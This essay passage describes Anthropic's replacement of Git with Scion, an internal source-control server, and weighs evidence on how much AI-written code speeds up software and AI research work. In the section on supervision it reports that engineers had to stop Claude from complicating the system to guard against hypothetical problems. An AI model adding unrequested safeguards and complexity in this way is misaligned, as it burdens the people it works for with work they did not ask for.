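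Linus Torvalds designed Git for the Linux kernel, whose many maintainers each look after their own part. Every copy of a Git repository therefore contains the whole history. A programmer can record changes, compare versions and run blame offline, then send the work to colleagues later. Martí (2026), in *Git at any scale*, argues that hardly any company works in such a decentralised way, because they rely on one central host. Martí's employer, Cursor, has a competing product to promote, but Anthropic described its own use of Git in much the same terms.

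Git assumes that copying the repository is practical and that the shared code changes slowly enough for a copy to stay useful for a while, though it sets no limit on how many changes people make. Large companies outgrew those assumptions before coding agents existed. Facebook (2014) had thousands of commits a week in a single repository, and had foreseen two years earlier that its source control would soon hold back productivity.

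### Twenty-five million checkouts a day

Anthropic also keeps most of its code in one large repository, a monorepo. The history of the main branch takes up almost 100 GB, and a compressed copy of the current files more than 25 GB. CI alone makes about 25 million checkouts a day, or roughly 290 a second. If each one downloaded everything, the traffic would be:

25,000,000 × 25 GB = 625,000,000 GB, or 625 petabytes a day

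Anthropic never moved that much data. Git can fetch only the recent history or only certain folders, and can leave some files on the server until a program needs them. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic Scion* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the announcement, says Anthropic used all these methods. The company also kept ready-made snapshots of the repository and, at the peak, ran several hundred mirrors, which are internal copies that answer requests in place of the main server.

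These measures worked less well as merging sped up. A six-hour-old snapshot lacks 625 changes at May's rate and 7,500 at 30,000 a day, and every machine that starts from it must fetch them. Partial copies also made comparisons and blame harder, because both depend on the history those copies leave out.

Merges were a small part of the load. Even on a day with 30,000 merges, 25 million checkouts are more than 800 per merged change, presumably because CI tests most changes several times and splits the tests across many machines.

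### How Scion works

Anthropic's engineers started from the fact that agents are always online. An agent that can ask a server at any moment doesn't need the whole repository on its own machine. A bug fix in Scion goes roughly like this:

1. The agent requests a working copy. By default, it gets only the folders it needs or a virtual copy, in which files appear to be present but download only when a program opens them. A tool that just has a question about the code can send it to the server and needs no copy at all.
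2. The agent edits a file and asks the server to commit the change. The server stores the new contents, compressed, under an address that it calculates from the contents themselves.
3. The server adds a "changeset" to a log. This lists the files that changed since the previous version, with the addresses of their new contents. A Git commit points instead to a description of the entire project.
4. If other changes have merged in the meantime, the server reapplies this one on top of them and merges it.

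With Git, a programmer normally commits on her own machine and sends the result later. In Scion, the work needed to make a commit depends on the size of the change, not the size of the repository. The fourth step matters more as merges become more frequent. At 30,000 merges a day, the latest version lasts about three seconds on average, so an agent that reapplied its own change could easily finish too late and have to start again. Facebook had moved this step to the server by 2017 to deal with the same competition between changes, according to typesanitizer's *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*.

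A log of changes is quick to write but slow to search. To find out who last edited a line, the server might have to read back through thousands of unrelated changesets. Scion therefore builds indexes, which Anthropic calls "derived data", and calculates each new entry from the one before it. If the index lists Ana as the author of all ten lines of a file, and Ben then replaces line 4, the new entry lists Ben for that line and Ana for the other nine. The server can calculate the entry immediately or when somebody requests it. Meta has a similar index, where the work of finding who last edited each line (a "blame" request) depends only on how many changes touched that file, so a file with 12 edits takes 12 steps even in a repository with a million changes.

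Scion's data is in standard services. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, notes that Scion relies on Spanner, Google's database service, and on blob storage, which holds very large numbers of files. No Scion server has a complete copy of the repository, so Anthropic can add servers as the load grows. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) also mentions tiered caches, which are layers of temporary storage that reduce requests to the main store. Caching works well with addresses calculated from contents because a file's address changes whenever the file does, so a cached copy can never be out of date.

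The main loss is the ability to work offline. When someone asked about this on the forum Hacker News, a Scion engineer replied that Claude, "by far the heaviest user", is always online anyway. That answers the question for agents, but an engineer using Git can also keep committing when the central host fails. A failure of Scion's servers would stop both people and agents. Every server also has to agree on the list of branches, so Anthropic discourages branches other than the main one and those for releases. It expects this requirement to become the next obstacle to growth.

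Anthropic says Scion needs 200 times less processing power and memory than the Git mirrors did. Checkouts for CI and research now take seconds instead of minutes, which freed a quarter of CI's processor capacity. The comparison is with hundreds of mirrors that were already hard to run, so a company with an ordinary repository shouldn't expect similar savings from replacing Git.

### Seven people, five months and an older design

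A team of seven built Scion and moved the monorepo to it in five months. In the same period, the team built code search, a system for controlling who can see and change what, and Antique, a code review tool that replaced pull requests with its own "change requests". Newman compares this with a similar migration at Google that took more than four years and a larger team, though he acknowledges that Google's task was harder.

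Scion's design was much less new than the announcement implied. The next day, *Anthropic's Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* (sunshowers, 2026) pointed out close similarities to Mononoke, Meta's open source server for source control. Like Scion, Mononoke stores each commit as a list of changed files and builds indexes from those lists. Rain, the blog's author, had led the design of Mononoke's data model in 2018. Anthropic had credited Meta's wider project, Sapling, only for lessons learned. A second post, *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke* (sunshowers, 2026), reported private confirmation that the copying was deliberate and that some of the same people had worked on both systems. Anthropic added a note crediting Mononoke on 15 October.

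Rain objected to the missing credit, not the copying, and still considered a rebuild in five months "quite an achievement". It seems right to judge the speed as that of a rebuild, because Meta had already spent about ten years learning which design worked and what went wrong in daily use, and Anthropic could start from those lessons. The three stories in Wolff's talk support this reading, since Claude did best on text input, where public standards already defined much of the correct behaviour.

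Claude also needed supervision. In a post quoted in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), the company said that adversarial review, in which one agent looks for flaws in another's work, was very effective but could be "myopic". It said skilled engineers had to stop Claude from complicating the system to guard against hypothetical problems.

### What a merge count shows

Anthropic's "more than tenfold" figure seems to compare May's daily average of 2,500 with the peak day, 9 September, which is the only day above 30,000 that Willison describes on the company's chart.

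| 2026 | Merges a day | Mostly counted as |
|---|---|---|
| January, weekdays | About 1,000 | Pull requests |
| Late May, weekdays | About 3,000 | Pull requests |
| Mid-July, weekdays | 6,000–8,000 | Antique change requests |
| Early September | About 17,000 | Antique change requests |
| 9 September | 30,401 | Antique change requests |

From late May to early September, the rise was a little under sixfold. That is still extraordinary for just over three months.

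The unit being counted also changed from pull requests to change requests, as the last column shows. If Antique encourages engineers to split one 300-line pull request into ten 30-line change requests, the count rises tenfold with no increase in code. The switch can't explain all of the growth, because merges more than doubled between mid-July and early September, when nearly all of them were already change requests. But changes may have kept shrinking after the switch, and Anthropic's announcement gives the number of merges but not their size.

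More of the merges may also be automatic. By July, Claude Tag was landing most of the product pull requests on Wolff's team. At Google, automated systems were already making more changes than developers by the mid-2010s, with about 24,000 on a typical workday compared with the developers' 16,000. Many automatic changes are useful but tiny, such as an update to one version number.

Still, people seem to set the pace at Anthropic. Newman was surprised to see merges fall on weekends, which they wouldn't do if agents were mostly finding and finishing work on their own. During a "quiet week" marked on the chart at the end of July, merges dropped below 1,000 a day, the level in January.

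The cause of the growth is uncertain too. Willison suspects it was the stronger Claude models that Anthropic released from June onwards. Antique and Scion arrived over the same months, and Anthropic says "every bottleneck we remove" immediately leads to more code. If so, part of the increase is changes nobody would have bothered to make when merging was slower. These are probably worth less on average, so a tenfold rise in merges is weak evidence of a tenfold rise in useful work.

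### Infrastructure as the new limit

Anthropic now describes its bottleneck as "source control, builds, and CI", which is close to what Wolff told his audience a year earlier. The case supports him well. Writing code evidently wasn't the bottleneck, since Anthropic's engineers and agents produced changes faster than Git could distribute them. Replacing Git also helped with CI, one of the slow steps he had singled out, because tests can't start until the checkout finishes.

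It supports his larger argument about feedback less strongly. Merging a change doesn't mean releasing it, and the monorepo holds research code and internal tools as well as products. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 30,000 changes reached a user or what anyone learned from them.

If the bottleneck moves from code to infrastructure, it may not last long there, because infrastructure is itself mostly code. Seven people with Claude replaced Git at Anthropic in five months, after a competitor's engineers had worked out the design. Agents can't shorten the wait for customers' reactions in the same way.

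Anthropic will not release Scion and says it isn't suitable for general use, but it expects other organisations to have the same trouble within months, according to The Register's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reinvents Source Control As Claude Floods the World With Code* (2026). Some already do, and have chosen less drastic remedies. The data company Databricks still uses Git for a monorepo with 20–50 GB of history, though typesanitizer, who works on it, spends time stopping agents from slowing repositories down. Uber's *GitFarm* describes a central service that runs Git commands for engineers and programs, so they don't need their own copy of the repository. Smaller teams have no such infrastructure to rebuild, but many of them use GitHub, where the growing number of changes is straining systems that every repository depends on, as Celenza (2026) reports in *Building Git infrastructure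 for agent-scale development*.

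## How much AI-written code speeds up the work

A count of merges shows how often a team changes its code, and Wolff's 90% is the share of that code Claude had a part in. Neither measures how much more useful work the team gets done. Calculating a speed-up from Claude's share also requires knowing how much code people still write themselves and how useful a line from Claude is.

### From a share of the code to a speed-up

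Suppose a team's engineers used to write 1,000 lines a month. They now write 500, and Claude writes 90% of the new total. The engineers' 500 lines are the other 10%, so the total is 5,000 lines, of which Claude wrote 4,500. If a line from Claude is worth 0.3 of a human line on average, Claude's part is worth 1,350 of the old lines. Adding the engineers' 500 gives 1,850, so the team produces 1.85 times as much as before. The general formula is:

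output relative to before = h(1 + v·s/(1 − s))

Here h is the number of lines people write now as a fraction of the number they wrote before, s is Claude's share of the new total, and v is the value of a line from Claude relative to a line from a person. The term s/(1 − s) is the number of lines Claude writes for each human line, which is 9 when s is 90%.

| Value of a Claude line (v) | People write a quarter of their former lines | People write half | People write as much as before |
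|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.85 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

Claude writes 90% of the code in every cell of this table, but one team produces less than half as much as before while another produces ten times as much.

Value here means how useful the code is, which is different from its quality. Claude may write a flawless dashboard that is worth very little because hardly anyone uses it. It may also write a short fix that stops a program from losing customers' files and is worth more than anything the engineers typed that month, so v can also be above 1. The formula has no separate term for review time, but that time affects h, because an engineer who spends the afternoon reviewing Claude's code writes less of her own.

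Cherny reported a share of 100% for his own work. The formula gives no answer at that share, because there are no human-written lines to compare with and any amount of output would give the same share.

In his October 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value. For his guess to be right, an AI-written line must be worth less than a third of a human-written line if people write half as much code as they used to, or less than a ninth if they write as much as before.

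A reader objected that engineers are responsible for what they merge, so the quality of Anthropic's code would have had to fall a lot for Greenblatt to be right. The reader expected at least a fourfold gain, which requires v to be about 0.8 if people write half as much code as before. This objection partly confuses quality with value, since a well-made tool can pass every review and still have little value. But the objection is partly right, because reviewing takes time, and a team would eventually stop reviewing code worth only a ninth as much as the code its members write themselves.

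### Anthropic's evidence about its own staff

According to the Anthropic Institute, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It started rising in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked independently for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the number was eight times its 2024 level, which the Institute calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The Institute adds that Anthropic doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad code, though Claude may still write longer code than necessary.

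In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The Institute expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

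The eightfold and fourfold figures are compatible. If people type half as much code as in 2024 and Claude's code brings the total to eight times the 2024 level, Claude writes 7.5 lines for each line an engineer wrote then. Output is then four times the old level if a line from Claude is worth a little under half a human line, but only twice the old level if it is worth a fifth. Both values are believable, and Anthropic hasn't published a measurement that shows which is closer. The two figures also cover different groups, one engineers and the other research staff.

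Claude's success rate in coding sessions, as judged by a Claude model, is indirect evidence of speed, because engineers lose time when a session fails. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and directing Claude and checking its work takes 10 minutes. If Claude fails, the engineer has lost the 10 minutes and still has to do the task. At a success rate of 26%, the average time is 54 minutes, so Claude barely helps. At 76%, the average is 24 minutes, and the engineer works about two and a half times as fast. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in six months, so Claude could have gone from saving little time to saving a lot, even if the judge was somewhat generous.

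Some of the largest time savings are on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on those errors. If the company would have given the problem at most two months of an engineer's time, the fixes were worth at most about that much to it.

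In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Unlike a comparison of this year's staff with last year's, this rules out the possibility that output rose only because Anthropic hired more productive people, but it doesn't rule out other causes. An employee might adopt a tool just as she starts a project that needs a lot of code, or become faster because she has learned the job. The company also closed more sales per salesperson, which is a more meaningful measure of output than lines of code, but fast-growing demand for Claude may have contributed to that increase.

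By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the limit, since even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An agent's hour can therefore be worth as much as an employee's only if most of the agent's work is safe to leave unread.

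### When METR timed developers

All of these figures come from a company that sells the tool, and most rely on people's impressions or on counts of code. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has tried to measure the effect directly. In its first trial, 16 experienced open source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, when AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

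In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, a gap of 39 percentage points, as Dubach (2026) notes. The measured slowdown is out of date, because the trial used models that are now several generations old, and mostly a different tool from Claude Code. But the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to discount later surveys, including Anthropic's.

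METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original group and by 4% for the new one. Both confidence intervals included zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR itself considered the result unreliable, chiefly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

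For example, suppose a developer has seven tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and three that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the seven, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 130 hours to 72.5, a saving of 44%. METR thinks such choices affected a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the error, but it regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

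In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These differences are in the expected direction, but the reanalysis can't recover the missing tasks, and developers had kept out some of the tasks most promising for AI.

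### Speed and value in 2026

Between February and April, METR (2026) then asked 349 technical workers to estimate AI's effect on their own work, wording the questions more carefully than earlier surveys had. About half of them regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

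This is the same distinction as v in the formula. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken three days by hand, and honestly report an enormous speed-up. But if she would never have spent three days on it, the gain in value is much smaller than the speed-up. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff include such tasks when they answer the company's surveys. The March poll was limited to projects people would have worked on anyway, to exclude these tasks, but respondents may not have kept to that limit.

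Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

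METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It criticised the survey's size and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The later survey had a larger sample, of 130 people, but respondents still had to imagine working without AI.

The newest experiment avoids that problem by not asking anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), all participants had the same job: to make a script for fine-tuning a model run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

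METR chose the task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. The result shows a large gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 within the same year, which makes the 2025 trials look even more dated. The total gain from AI also depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped. If it made people 1.2 times as fast as working alone, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If it doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. The task also had a clear score that an agent could check by itself, so the figure may not apply to design decisions such as where a to-do list belongs on a screen.

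### Faster coding at other companies

Developers can finish tasks sooner without their company delivering software sooner. DORA, a long-running Google research programme, surveys software teams about how often they release changes and how often those changes go wrong. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, DORA linked AI adoption to both higher delivery throughput and greater instability.

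The balance between those two effects depends on how serious the failures are. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and 5 of them fail. With AI it releases 130 and 13 fail, so the number of good changes rises from 95 to 117, or 23%. But if each failure takes two engineers three days to repair, the eight extra failures use up 48 engineer-days. That is more than two engineers' full time for the month, which could cancel the gain for a team of ten. The link is also only a correlation. Companies that adopt AI quickly may already have released often and taken more risks.

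Amdahl's law also keeps company-wide gains below individual ones. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of producing software, so even if coding took no time, the whole process would be only 33–54% faster. But agents now also help with testing, review and repairs, which raises that limit.

The title's claim that productivity hasn't moved is too strong. METR's second trial could not measure the gain reliably, so it doesn't show that there was none, and DORA's throughput result suggests some improvement.

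Companies that gain the most seem to change more than their coding. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reported that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Wolff says his own team also changed its planning, releases and reviews along with its coding. But the study covered only Claude customers, so it wouldn't include companies that had tried Claude and given up.

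### From product code to research

Anthropic also uses Claude to develop the next Claude, so many people read a figure like Wolff's as a sign of how fast AI will improve. The connection is real but indirect. Research needs a lot of code, and one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to this researcher, AI had led people to try far more ideas. But somebody still has to choose the ideas, and a computer has to run the experiments.

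Claude is already very good at research with a fixed goal and a score. The Anthropic Institute reports that Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The improvement is real because all the models and people started with the same code, though the exact multiples depend on how inefficient that code was.

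Claude also did well in a larger project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the possible improvement in a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. In real Claude Code sessions from early 2026, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

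The researcher was known to have chosen badly at these moments, so the models could win relatively easily. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results imply that if researchers choose badly in a fraction q of all moments, the model's suggestion is better than theirs in a fraction 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of all moments. With q at 10%, that is 24%. Its suggestion would be better more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of moments. So the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The 64% does suggest that Claude would be useful as a second opinion when a project seems stuck.

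The judge's comparison is another weakness, because it set the known result of the researcher's choice against a guess about the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. A suggestion that sounds sensible can fail for reasons that appear only when somebody tries it.

Other evidence also suggests that Claude is further along in coding than in running research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), far below the share of code it writes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

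### How fast one lab is moving

An AI lab can become much faster without full automation. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team concluded that the models' performance on clearly defined tasks was now improving about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. Brinsa reports that progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, but that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including models from other labs lowered the figure to 1.4. METR also relied on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment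 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. From these two numbers, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated how much AI alone was speeding up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7 times. That figure fits a calculation in which the causes multiply:

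2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 from AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

Multiplied together, these give the full factor of 2. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and the same calculation would then give 1.2 or 2.4 for AI's part. The 80% is also a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

### What that implies about researchers' speed

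For the whole lab's progress to speed up by a factor of 1.7, its researchers have to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because researchers find better training methods and partly because companies use more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half the progress. To double the total while computing power grows as before, better methods have to contribute three times as much (1.5 instead of 0.5), so researchers must find them three times as fast.

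Finding methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic model where the pace of discovery is the square root of their product. With the same computing power, tripling the pace then takes nine times the labour. The following table applies these assumptions to several speed-ups:

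| Researchers' labour | Pace of finding new methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 times | 3 | 2 |

On these assumptions, the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI requires researchers to be about six times as productive. Cotra suggests that doubling progress may actually require them to be about ten times as productive, because a lab that works faster runs out of easy ideas sooner. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is weak evidence, because the staff voted with emoji in Slack and the calculation depends on several guesses.

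By the same table, the fourfold output staff reported in the March poll would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. For one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed an AI speedup of only 1.2 times in May, which corresponds to researchers being twice as productive. Staff may have overestimated their gains by a factor of two, much as METR's survey would suggest. It's also possible that they were right and their extra work took several months to show up in finished models.

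Greenblatt's guess of a less than twofold speed-up was about engineers in 2025, so the later figures don't refute it. But he seems to have underestimated how much the speed-up would grow. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Faster coding may eventually stop helping if the lab runs short of computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this hasn't happened yet, because extra labour has already contributed to a roughly twofold acceleration. That counts against the strongest claims that computing power limits research, but it doesn't rule out a limit later. If researchers can prepare ten experiments in an afternoon but the company only has enough free chips to run three, a better coding agent won't produce the other seven results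 any sooner.
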